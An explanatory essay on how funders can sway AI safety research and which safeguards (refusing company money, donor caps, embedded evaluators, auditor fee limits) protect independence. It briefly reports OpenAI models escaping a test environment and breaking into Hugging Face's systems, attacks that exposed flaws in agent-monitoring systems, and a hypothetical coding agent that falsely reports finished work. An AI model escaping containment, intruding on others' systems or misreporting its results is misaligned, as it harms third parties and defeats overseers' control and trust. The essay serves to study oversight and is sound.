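# Institutional safeguards for the independence of AI safety research

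## How funders can influence research, and what a safeguard has to block

AI safety research studies how advanced AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. It ranges from experiments on how models behave to inspections of how companies run their own systems. Much of its funding comes from the companies that build those systems, people who got rich from them, or a few large donors. Any of these funders may care how a study turns out. Safeguards for independence are rules, contract terms and structures meant to stop a funder from shaping what researchers study, find and publish. Medicine and journalism have used many of them since long before AI safety was a field.

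### Who pays

AI companies, meaning the developers of the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, employ their own safety researchers and also pay outsiders. For example, Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for independent evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). A company that pays for a study of its own product is a sponsor, meaning a funder with a commercial stake in the result.

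Founders, employees and early investors also give from their private wealth, often through foundations, and other foundations give money made elsewhere. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) maps these ties and finds a recurring pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between all of them. The chief executive of the evaluator Guidelight, for example, previously advised OpenAI on policy and ran the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, a charity that funds the field. Such connections are grounds for asking about influence, but they don't prove it.

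Governments also run testing centres, and public funding brings its own pressures. Staff of the American centre, an independent division of the Commerce Department, have been reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

These funders prefer different results. A company about to release a model gains from a reassuring test result. A foundation that exists to reduce catastrophic risk might, if anything, prefer an alarming one, and a government may dislike findings that make its policy look bad. A rule against company money therefore doesn't prevent influence from foundations or governments.

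### Outside and embedded evaluators

Researchers who study a company's own systems need its permission and often its money. An outside evaluator is an organisation that tests an AI company's models or practices but is not owned by that company. Until 2026 most outside evaluators worked remotely, sending test questions to a model. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a closer arrangement, in which "embedded evaluators" have much the same access to internal systems, staff and documents as employees do, and usually work in the company's offices.

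METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, ran the first pilot in March 2026. One staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. A second engagement followed an accident in which OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during internal testing and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating, though they could not query the model involved.

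The companies made their pledges on 12 September 2026, and Nolan (2026) reported Anthropic's that day in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), committed the company to "ongoing, employee-like access" for a team of embedded evaluators. They would verify that Anthropic keeps to its safety practices, report incidents, and help to assess models during and after training. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-like access, which Mowshowitz (2026) dates to the same day in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Charnock and colleagues record that Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft signalled general support.

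Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that a METR team had begun to receive such access by 15 October. OpenAI's version is narrower. Its 16 November announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, lists four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen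 the relationships. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme but judged that it does not meet Altman's promise, which is a fair judgment on these facts.

### Six points at which a funder can act

In a hypothetical study, an AI company pays a small nonprofit institute to find out whether the company's coding agent, a program that writes and tests software on its own, reports when it has failed. The researchers give the agent 500 tasks and count how often it reports success on a task it did not complete. The company can influence this study through the choice of question and researcher, the design, the analysis, publication, and the renewal of funding.

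A funder can influence which question gets studied. The institute had wanted to test the agents that the company uses in its own research, where a false report could hide a failed safety check. The company offered to pay for a study of the version it sells to customers. Every number in the eventual report may be correct, but the more worrying question stays open because nobody had the money to pursue it. According to *The Commercial Determinants of Health and Evidence Synthesis (CODES)*, a guide for people who review health research, it is well documented that money from the food, soft drink, tobacco, gambling and drug industries similarly shifts research towards topics that suit the industry.

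A company can influence research without pressuring anyone, by choosing researchers who sincerely hold the views it likes. For example, if three institutes could do the work, the company might sign with the one whose last report on it was the mildest. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes standard terms of engagement, partly so that companies cannot shop around for a favourable auditor.

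A sponsor can change a study's result substantially through its design, without anyone making a false statement. Suppose an AI agent hides half of its failures on any kind of task. On 500 easy tasks it fails 20 times and hides 10 of those failures, so the study reports hidden failures on 2 per cent of tasks. On 500 hard tasks it fails 250 times and hides 125, and the figure is 25 per cent. If typical customer tasks are easy, a sponsor who asks the researchers to test only those cuts the reported figure by more than nine tenths, though the agent is equally dishonest on both sets. Drug companies can make similar choices about doses, patients, the length of a trial and the treatment used for comparison. In *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, Sismondo (2021) reports that Merck used most of these techniques in one or another of its trials of the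 painkiller rofecoxib. Brundage and colleagues found that AI developers can substantially influence the timing and scope of assessments that draw on non-public information.

Suppose instead that the researchers insisted on including the hard tasks and found all 125 false reports. In 75 of them, the agent had written that the work was "essentially complete". The company's staff read a draft and argue that these cases are ambiguous. If the team agrees and drops them, 50 remain and the rate falls to 10 per cent. The argument might be reasonable, but the team accepted it after everyone knew how it would change the result. Analysis can be much more misleading than this. Sismondo cites documents from litigation against the drug maker Forest Laboratories, whose employees published conclusions about the antidepressant citalopram that the trial data could not support.

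At publication the company might block the report, hold it back until the product is on sale, or strike out a passage as confidential. It might also leave the numbers unchanged but press for a softer summary, which is the only part many readers see. Selective publication distorts the literature even when each paper in it is accurate. Antidepressant trials that companies submitted to regulators were much more likely to appear in journals if their results were positive, so the drugs looked better supported than they were.

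A funder can also influence research through the prospect of renewal. The institute's grant pays half of its staff and ends in June. Even if the company never mentions this, the prospect of losing the grant bears on every earlier decision, from which question to propose to how to word the summary. Funders can withhold more than money. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to writing trial protocols, points out that support may take the form of free drugs, equipment or statistical services. In AI safety, a company can provide free use of models, computing power and, for an embedded evaluator, access to its offices. An evaluator that takes no money from a company can therefore still depend on it. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has over it.

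### What sponsorship does to results in medicine

The best evidence that such influence has a cumulative effect comes from drug and device trials. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review for the medical research network Cochrane, covers 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies with others. By Sismondo's count, those papers covered more than 8,000 trials. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to report favourable efficacy results (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to draw favourable overall conclusions (1.19 to 1.51). If 50 in every 100 independent studies reported favourable efficacy results, the first ratio implies that about 64 in every 100 sponsored studies would.

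Differences in study quality, as usually measured, did not explain the gap. Sponsored and other studies did equally well on assigning patients to treatments, follow-up and selective reporting of outcomes. Sponsored studies did better on blinding, which keeps people in the trial from knowing who received which treatment. A careful reader with a standard checklist would therefore have missed the problem. Conclusions also matched results less often in sponsored studies, which fits with pressure on the wording.

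It is harder to say how much of the gap is due to bias. Lundh and colleagues rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. Nobody assigned sponsors to trials at random, and a company that pays only for trials it expects to favor its product would produce such a gap without misconduct. Sismondo concludes without qualification that industry funding biases outcomes, which is a stronger claim than the comparison supports. Still, choosing trials this way influences which questions are studied.

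The later paper *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports similar results for 409 industry-sponsored trials. Results favoured the sponsor in 92 per cent of trials funded by industry alone and in 80 per cent of those with mixed funding. Both figures are probably higher than for trials in general, since trials of successful treatments attract more citations.

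Some caution is needed in applying these numbers to AI. Sismondo notes that drug companies send roughly 70 to 75 per cent of their trial spending to contract research firms, so "sponsorship" in this literature often means that the company ran the study. The closest parallel in AI safety is an evaluation that a company commissions, scopes and helps to write up. A donation to an institute that sets its own programme is a much weaker parallel.

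### Independence in fact and in appearance

An organisation is independent in fact if the funder's interests do not change what it studies, finds or publishes. It is independent in appearance if an informed outsider would have no good reason to suspect such influence. Under METR's policy, which Bak-Coleman quotes, staff test for independence in appearance by listing every potential conflict of interest, meaning a financial or personal tie that could bias someone's judgement. They then ask whether a reasonable person outside METR who read the full list would have "materially less trust" in the assessment.

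A safeguard can protect research findings and still leave doubts about the researchers' independence. METR says it takes no funding from the leading AI companies, but *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports complaints about its personal ties. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR says he joined after the investigation had ended. People in the field reply that it has always been small and that former company staff are well suited to testing models. These ties don't show that METR distorted a finding, but a ban on company money doesn't address objections to them.

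The opposite failure is less visible. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting trials, calls for a statement of the funder's role in design, conduct, analysis and reporting. If the company in the invented study had kept out of all four, the institute could truthfully say so, and most readers would be satisfied. But the company would still have chosen the question and the institute, and it would still decide in June about the next grant.

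Appearances matter especially for embedded evaluators, because they see confidential material and the public has to take their word for much of it. Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially, but it is paying Accenture to evaluate it. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture has clients in many industries, so the fee need not make it dependent, but outsiders still see a company paying its own evaluator.

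No single arrangement covers all six points. The table shows where each of the main safeguards is meant to work.

| Safeguard | How it is supposed to work | Points it is meant to protect |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing money from AI companies | The company has no payment to attach conditions to or withdraw | All six, but only against pressure that works through money |
| Spreading funding and capping any one donor's share | The organisation can survive the loss of any single donor | Renewal; choice of question |
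| Endowments and irrevocable gifts | The donor cannot take the money back | Renewal; choice of question |
| Pooled funds | A separate body collects money from several funders and decides what to support | Choice of question; choice of researcher; renewal |
| A third party that chooses and pays the evaluator | The company cannot pick a lenient evaluator or drop a strict one | Choice of researcher; renewal |
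| Firewalls and independent boards | People who deal with funders have no say over the research | Choice of question; design; analysis; publication |
| Conflict-of-interest rules | Staff disclose their ties and stay out of work that those ties affect | Choice of researcher; analysis |
| Publication rights | The contract lets researchers publish whatever they find | Publication |
| Preregistration and registered reports | Researchers fix their plan before they know the results; for a registered report, a journal also accepts the article at that stage | Design (registered reports); analysis; publication |

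## Refusing money from AI companies

A policy of refusing money from AI companies is difficult to define because the money reaches researchers by several routes, and the organisation has to decide which ones to prohibit.

### What counts as company money

The clearest example of money an institute might refuse is an AI company's grant for the institute's general work. A company may also pay a fee for a specified piece of work, such as an evaluation of one model. The contract puts the price and the conditions in writing, but an institute that wants more contracts has much the same reason to please the company as one that wants its grant renewed.

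Gifts from employees are harder to classify. An engineer at an AI company who gives $20,000 of her own savings is not acting for her employer, and she may well want the evaluator to be strict. But she probably owns shares in the company, and a damaging report could lower their value. If her employer matches staff donations, the evaluator also receives company money.

An employee who resigns but keeps her shares still has a financial interest in the company, and an early investor who never worked there may have far more at stake. Because a rule about where donors work misses both of them, the rule would have to cover what donors own. Donors would then have to disclose their holdings, and the rule would need a threshold, since ordinary pension funds hold shares in Microsoft and in Google's parent company.

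The organization also has to specify in its policy whether it will accept free computing power and model use. Evaluators may need to run a model many thousands of times, and companies charge for this by the amount of text processed.

### METR's policy

METR reports that it has not accepted funding from AI companies, whether as grants or fees. It doesn't object to fees in general. Although most of its income comes from donations, a small part comes from a contract to help the European AI Office, a European Union body, assess the risk of losing control of AI.

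METR also refuses donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees". The phrase "at the direction of" covers gifts through a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity from which the donor recommends grants. Wealthy people often give this way, and although the charity legally makes the gift, the employee has chosen who gets it. Enforcement probably depends partly on donors' honesty. METR prints the ban beside its recommendation to give through every.org, a platform that passes gifts on in batches. The batches arrive unrestricted, so these donors cannot tie their money to a topic.

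METR's earlier rule was looser. Its founder, Beth Barnes, wrote in *FYI: METR is actively fundraising!* that METR was open to gifts from individual employees of AI companies, with constraints such as excluding senior decision-makers and keeping these gifts below half of its funding. She listed this among METR's "conflicting incentives". The ceiling offered little protection, since an organisation that suddenly lost 45 per cent of its income would probably have to cut staff. The present ban removes that risk, but it also turns away people who understand the work and want to fund it.

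The ban does not cover donations from former employees of AI companies or early investors in them. METR's list of supporters includes Schmidt Sciences, which former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt founded with his wife. METR has also received gifts recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. This funding does not break METR's rule or show that anyone influenced its work.

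Bak-Coleman thinks such indirect ties still matter. He asks how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and the money reached evaluators through a charity called "Carboniferous Giving". He expects the objection that some billionaires have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles and that former employees have sold their shares, and he answers that the problem is structural, whatever the individuals intend.

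This objection applies more to independence in appearance than to independence in fact. Anthropic cannot order an investor to stop supporting METR, and an investor who pays for safety research may want bad news about the company to come out. But an outsider who knows only that the donor's fortune rises with Anthropic's value would still have reason to question METR's independence. METR could extend its ban to all wealth from AI, but it would then lose some of the field's most willing donors.

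### Where other organisations draw the line

The AI Now Institute, which studies the social consequences of AI and the industry behind it, has taken no money from corporate donors since mid-2022, whether or not they develop AI. Foundations fund it, generally without earmarking grants for particular projects, which also limits their influence on which questions it studies. AI Now's published statement does not cover gifts from individuals or free computing. That gap matters less than it would at METR, because policy research rarely requires access to an unreleased model.

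AVERI, an auditing nonprofit headed by Miles Brundage, refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives, but accepts credits for running models from six companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, according to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). AVERI therefore seems willing to accept a gift from an ordinary engineer at a frontier AI company, which METR would turn down. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* allows gifts from anyone at an AI company, and employees of OpenAI and Anthropic supplied 38 per cent of Transluce's revenue in 2025.

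Apollo Research accepts money from companies on conditions, which it sets out in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). Apollo argues there that evaluators deserve fair pay and should model themselves on larger, established industries. It generally asks its clients for a fee at market value. It turns down work if the pay depends on the outcome or if the job would misrepresent its research, and it keeps staff with a financial interest in a company out of that company's evaluation. It also refuses grants and investments outside the contract from any organisation it evaluates or expects to evaluate.

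The ban on side payments is sensible, because a generous grant alongside a modest fee could reward a mild report just as a bonus would. Apollo accepts the kind of payment that METR avoids, on the theory that a fixed price for defined work is safer than open-ended donations. But even if the price is fair, the company can read the report before deciding who gets the next contract. Other research groups also do paid work. Epoch AI's *Support Us* lists model evaluations for xAI in 2025 and a small pilot of a new benchmark for Anthropic in 2024.

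### Cash and benefits in kind

METR uses what it calls "significant free tokens". One reason to treat tokens differently from cash is that an evaluator can't use them to pay rent or salaries. Another is that an evaluator that had to buy them would be giving donors' money to the companies it examines.

An institute can come to depend on free tokens from an AI company just as it can on a grant. Suppose an institute has $2 million a year and expects to spend $400,000 of it on running models. If a company supplies the tokens, the institute can hire two more researchers with the money it saves. If the company later withdraws them, the institute has to find $400,000 or let the researchers go. Free tokens also make the company's models cheaper to study than a competitor's, which could affect what the institute studies.

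The institute could avoid all this by paying the public price, but that works only for released models, because internal documents and models still in training have no public price. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, an early account of METR's work with AI companies, describes companies providing compute credits and some non-public access for informal pilots, when METR had no formal commitments that access would continue.

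Embedded evaluators receive even more in-kind support. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic supplied METR's team with company equipment and workspace. These are inexpensive, and company machines may help keep confidential material secure, so it would be odd to treat them as a bribe. But only Anthropic can grant the permission to work on its premises and systems that comes with them. Anthropic itself holds that evaluators should not depend operationally on the company they assess. A team that can work only on the company's premises and systems has trouble meeting that standard, whoever funds it.

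METR acknowledges in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that its work relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that this affected the design of the pilot, for example by leading it to offer them a "silent exit option". METR took no cash from companies but still adjusted the study to keep them willing to take part. The adjustment may have been worth it, since there would have been no study without their cooperation.

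### The precedent of tobacco money

Medical researchers have argued for longer about whether to refuse an industry's money. Some schools of public health, including Harvard's, decline tobacco funding, and in 2010 the journal *PLOS Medicine* stopped considering research that tobacco companies had paid for. In 2003 the *BMJ* published a study, partly funded by the tobacco industry, in which James Enstrom and Geoffrey Kabat found no clear link between a spouse's smoking and deaths among Californians who had never smoked. The editor, Richard Smith, defended publishing it and argued that a ban on such papers would be against science. In 2013 his successor, Fiona Godlee, and the editors of several sister journals stopped accepting research funded by the tobacco industry.

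Supporters of the bans point out that tobacco companies used research for decades to create doubt about harms they knew about. They argue that disclosing the funding isn't enough, because readers cannot correct for studies that the company suppressed or for a design that it chose to hide an effect. They add that a respected journal or university lends the industry credibility. Opponents reply that editors should judge a study by its methods, that other industries have distorted research as well, and that a ban restricts academic freedom. In 2007 the regents of the University of California considered a ban and settled on a compromise, under which each proposal for tobacco funding needs a special scientific review and a chancellor's approval.

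There is good evidence that authors with tobacco industry ties reached different conclusions from other authors. Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 review articles in *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (1998). Of the 31 by authors with industry ties, 29 concluded that passive smoking is not harmful. Only 10 of the other 75 did. Part of this gap could exist because the industry sought out researchers who already agreed with it. A journal that turned those researchers away would not change their minds.

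Evidence on what the bans themselves changed is much weaker. Rejected papers can appear elsewhere. *Tobacco papers and tobacco industry ties in Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* (Velicer, St. Helen and Glantz, 2018) examined the 52 papers on tobacco or nicotine that the journal published between January 2013 and June 2015. Authors with industry ties wrote 50 of them, of which 38 drew conclusions favourable to the industry and none drew unfavourable ones. The industry therefore still had somewhere to publish, though the study doesn't show that any of these papers would otherwise have gone to a journal with a ban. Companies can also route money through a new body, as Philip Morris International did with a foundation in 2017. No study seems to have measured whether the bans changed the conclusions of tobacco research as a whole.

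The comparison between tobacco and AI is imperfect, and the difference counts against refusing AI companies' money. A scientist can buy cigarettes in a shop without any ties to the company that makes them, but an evaluator who cuts ties with an AI company can buy access only to its released models, not to the more capable ones it uses internally.

### What refusal costs

Barnes worries mainly about staffing. METR has to assess companies' arguments that their models are safe, and these arguments are becoming more complex and more dependent on details of training. It therefore has to compete for people who could work at AI companies instead, where pay is, in her word, "skyrocketing". Fundraising limits its hiring to some degree. An evaluator that could not afford such people might miss flaws in a safety argument even if it were fully independent.

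So far METR has met this problem by raising more from other donors. METR's *Careers* page advertises base salaries competitive with those of top AI labs, although these exclude shares, which can be a large part of a company's offer. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR estimated that each of its main lines of work could make excellent use of about $5 million in 2026. In August 2026, METR's *Updates* recorded commitments of around $71 million over the previous six months. The commitments may cover several years, but refusing AI companies' money has plainly not left METR short of funds. However, METR is unusually well known, and a new institute could find it much harder to attract donors. Even Transluce, which is fairly well known, would have had to replace more than a third of its 2025 revenue under METR's rule.

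Refusal may also leave work undone. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* argues that philanthropy is too unpredictable and too small to support independent assessment at the scale required. Relying on donors may be unfair too, because they end up paying to test the products of very rich companies. One reply is that only some evaluators need to refuse. Firms paid by AI companies could do routine testing, while organisations without company money concentrate on assessments that the public cannot check for itself. This works only if companies cooperate with both, and a company could prefer the evaluators it pays.

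METR can't do this work without access from AI companies, so it would depend on them whether or not it took their money. Refusing the money still limits the damage, because a company that withdraws access can stop a project but can't keep METR from paying its staff. The protection is incomplete, because some donors presumably support METR for the access it gets, and fear of losing that access can influence researchers much as fear of losing a grant does.

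There is very little evidence that refusing company money leads to different findings in AI safety. METR does publish unwelcome results about companies whose tokens it uses. In October 2026, it reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had found new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. But OpenAI had agreed to the exercise and stood to benefit from learning about the faults, and a paid team might have reported the same ones. The Cochrane review of drug and device trials did not examine what happened when an institution began to refuse sponsors. Nobody appears to have run a direct test, which would give a paid and an unpaid evaluator the same model, access and questions, and then compare their reports.

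## Spreading funding across donors and limiting any one donor's share

An evaluator that refuses money from AI companies has to raise funds elsewhere. If one foundation then provides most of its income, that foundation could force it to close by withdrawing support, just as a company could have. Many organisations therefore try to raise money from several donors, and some cap the share any one donor can give.

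### What a donor can threaten

The damage a donor can do by leaving depends on its share of the organisation's income and on the organisation's reserves. Suppose an institute spends $4 million a year, gets half of it from one foundation and has $1 million in the bank. If the foundation leaves and the institute keeps spending at the same rate, the reserves last six months. If the foundation had supplied 10 per cent, the reserves would last two and a half years. As a rule of thumb, the reserves last for their size in years of spending, divided by the lost donor's share.

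*Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a blog post that draws on tax filings, reports that Redwood Research's revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024. Redwood spent $2.9 million in 2024, and its assets fell to $6.5 million, enough for about two more years at that rate. The drop in revenue may not mean that a donor left, because charities often book a multi-year grant in the year they receive it. In November 2025 Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, awarded Redwood $36.6 million, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. Without reserves, Redwood might have had to shut down or take money on almost any terms before then.

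Money that a donor has promised but not paid protects independence less than money already paid. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew the unpaid part of a grant it had recommended to one person, citing public statements that it found objectionable.

### Counting effective donors

An institute with a long list of donors can still depend on one of them. Economists measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared shares. If four donors supply 50, 20, 20 and 10 per cent of an institute's income, the index is 0.25 + 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.34. A single donor would give an index of 1, and *n* equal donors would give 1/*n*. The inverse of the index is therefore called the effective number of donors. Here it is 1/0.34, or 2.9, so the institute's income is about as concentrated as if it came from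 three equal donors.

That calculation treats the four donors as independent. Suppose the two largest both hold their fortunes in shares of the same AI company. A fall in the share price could stop both gifts at once, and both donors would lose money if the institute's report damaged the company. Counting them as one source that supplies 70 per cent of the funding raises the index to 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54 and lowers the effective number to 1.9.

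Either count can be right, depending on the risk. It makes sense to count the people who decide if the worry is that a donor will take offence and leave, and to count fortunes if the worry is a market crash or a shared interest in the findings. An institute should also publish its largest donor's share, because the index can obscure it. Three equal donors give almost the same index as the four in the example, but losing the largest donor would remove a third of income instead of half.

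Transluce publishes enough information to estimate a range for its effective number of donors. Anthropic employees supplied 32 per cent of its 2025 revenue and OpenAI employees 6 per cent, and Transluce doesn't break down the other 62 per cent. If each company's employees count as one source, they contribute 0.106 to the index. If a single donor gave all the rest, the index would be 0.49, or 2.0 effective donors. If thousands of people gave the rest in tiny amounts, there would be about 9.4 effective donors. Counting the employees of both companies as one source, on the theory that AI share prices tend to move together, lowers the range to between 1.9 and 6.9.

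The range is too wide to show whether Transluce depends on any one donor. It could overstate dependence, because Anthropic's employees make their own decisions about giving and no one of them may matter much. It could also understate it, because Transluce counts as employees only people who worked for Anthropic when they gave, so the 62 per cent includes gifts from former employees who still own shares. Transluce could clear up much of this by publishing its largest donor's share, without naming the donor.

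### A tax test for charities

American tax law uses a numerical "public support test" to measure how widely a charity raises its money. A charity that passes counts as a public charity, and one that fails may become a private foundation, the category meant for organisations with one or a few backers. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) sets out the calculation, and the IRS's *Exempt organizations annual reporting requirements* summarises it.

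At least a third of the charity's total support over the current year and the previous four must come from government or the general public. A gift from an individual, company or private foundation counts as public support only up to 2 per cent of that total, and gifts from close relatives and certain related parties are treated as coming from one donor. Grants from government and other publicly supported charities generally count in full.

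Suppose an institute receives $10 million over five years, so that at most $200,000 from each donor counts as public support. A foundation gives $6 million, of which $200,000 counts. Four people give $500,000 each, and $800,000 of their combined $2 million counts. Small donors give the remaining $2 million, all of which counts. Public support comes to $3 million, or 30 per cent, which is below the required share. The institute can still qualify if it has at least 10 per cent public support, keeps trying to attract more, and persuades the tax authority that it is public in character, for example because its board represents a broad range of interests.

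A charity that passes in one year keeps its status for the next. If it fails both versions of the test two years in a row, it becomes a private foundation from the start of the second year. It then pays tax on its investment income and faces stricter rules, and its donors can generally deduct less of what they give.

The public support test is a poor safeguard for research. Nonprofit Issues, an advisory publication, points out that one donor could supply up to two-thirds of a charity's support without the charity failing the test. Such a charity would have at most about 2.3 effective donors. Yet a charity funded equally by sixteen private donors would fall short of the required one-third, because the test counts at most 2 per cent from each, or 32 per cent in total. The law rewards a broad base of small gifts but does not rule out a dominant donor. A charity may also exclude an unusually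 large and unexpected gift from the calculation. The Tax Adviser's *Public support for not-for-profits* gives the example of a $100 million donation, which could easily make the recipient dependent on its donor.

### The fee limit for auditors

Accountants have a rule that comes closer to what an AI evaluator needs, because it concerns money from the organisation under examination. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) writes an ethics code that many countries follow. IESBA's *Revisions to the Fee-related Provisions of the Code* sets a threshold of 15 per cent for the share of an audit firm's total fees that comes from a "public interest entity" it audits, such as a listed company or bank. This share includes all fees from the client, including those for tax advice or consulting.

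If the result exceeds 15 per cent, the auditor has to tell the client's board. If it does so two years in a row, the auditor must consider whether a review by an accountant outside the firm, before the firm signs the second year's opinion, would reduce the threat enough. If it would, the auditor must arrange the review. After five such years the firm has to give up the audit unless there is a compelling public-interest reason to stay, a regulator or professional body agrees, and the outside reviews continue. For other clients the threshold is 30 per cent over five years, and the code does not force the auditor to leave.

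There is little evidence for the 15 per cent threshold. When IESBA last revised the rule, it kept the figure because it was "not aware of any specific evidence" for reconsidering it. That does not show that auditors become less strict above 15 per cent. Another weakness is that the outside reviewer may come from another firm in the auditor's own international network, according to IESBA's staff guidance, *Revised Fee-related Provisions of the Code* (2022).

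The same guidance tells auditors to take payment in kind into account. Under a similar rule, an AI evaluator would have to put a value on its free use of a company's models, which could take it over the threshold even if it received no cash from the company.

The 32 per cent share that Transluce gets from Anthropic employees is more than twice the auditors' limit. The comparison is loose because these are donations from individuals, not fees from Anthropic. The auditors' sequence of steps would still be worth copying. Transluce could have another evaluator review its reports on Anthropic while the share stays high, but a rule that forced it to stop evaluating Anthropic after five years would be harder to justify. IESBA accepts a lack of other suitable firms as a possible reason to let an auditor stay, and AI companies have far fewer evaluators to choose from than most companies have auditors.

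### Coefficient Giving's share of the field

Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the donor most likely to exceed any cap on one donor's share at most AI safety nonprofits. It mainly advises Good Ventures, the foundation through which Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, give away the fortune he made as a co-founder of Facebook.

The sums in Manifund's list of funders imply that Coefficient supplied about 72 per cent of the listed giving in 2025 and will supply about 54 per cent in 2026. Its giving is expected to grow from $409 million to $1 billion over the same period, so its share is falling only because other funders' giving is expected to grow faster. By the Herfindahl index, funding in 2025 was as concentrated as if it came from about 1.8 equal-sized funders, and that number should rise to about 3.0 in 2026.

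These figures are rough. Manifund warns that many entries are best guesses and that some money appears twice, and the list leaves out most government funding and the companies' own research. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives a narrower total of $351 million for 2025, covering technical safety, security and fieldbuilding. Coefficient's share would be 69 per cent of that total. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* estimates the share at only 30 to 40 per cent, but it uses a total of $336 million since 2017, which is less than Coefficient committed in 2025 alone.

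Even the improvement in 2026 is smaller than it looks. Moskovitz is also paying for $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main round this year, so an institute with grants from both Coefficient and the Fund may be relying on his money for both. The OpenAI Foundation, the second-largest funder on the list with an expected $250 million, owns a large stake in OpenAI. An evaluator that replaced Coefficient's money with the foundation's would depend less on Moskovitz but more on the value of OpenAI, a company it might have to assess.

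More such money is probably coming. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if OpenAI and Anthropic go public. TNW argues that the budget for scrutinising AI would then shrink whenever AI valuations fell. That seems right for donors who give from shares they still hold, but less so for those who have already sold.

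An individual organisation's funding can be more concentrated than the field's. In January 2026 the research nonprofit FAR.AI announced more than $30 million in new commitments and named Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its main supporters (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, 2026). A copy of the grant record in Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI* shows that $28.7 million of FAR.AI's money came from one three-year Coefficient grant. Unless the total was well above $30 million, Coefficient supplied around nine-tenths of it, and FAR.AI had little more than one effective donor for this round.

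Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) argues that other funders could correct Coefficient's blind spots, and adds that many of its top grantees want only a minority of their funding to come from any single source. Luke Muehlhauser, who works on AI grants at Coefficient, wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) that some good organisations still have funding gaps because they are trying to diversify and money from other sources is scarcer.

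A self-imposed cap also gives smaller donors more power than their share suggests. Suppose an institute accepts no more than half its income from Coefficient and is already at that limit. If another donor withdraws $500,000, the institute has to turn away the same amount from Coefficient or break its own rule. Coefficient describes the same effect for new donations as an implicit match, in which a dollar from someone else allows about a dollar from Good Ventures.

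None of this shows that Coefficient has pressured a researcher. It is not an AI company and has no product to protect. But when one funder is this large, its personal ties and mistakes affect most of the field. Coefficient's co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found no evidence that his job has influenced Coefficient's grants. If Coefficient were one of twenty equal funders, few people would need to ask whether it had. Coefficient has also sped up its decisions, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the lead investigator. Two people can therefore decide whether an institute keeps most of its income.

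### The collapse of FTX

AI safety research lost a major donor in 2022 when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. FTX and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had launched the Future Fund that February, and by September it had committed about $160 million to AI safety and other causes. On 10 November, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy, the fund's staff resigned and warned that it would probably be unable to honour many of its grants. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* estimates that AI safety lost roughly $32 million a year.

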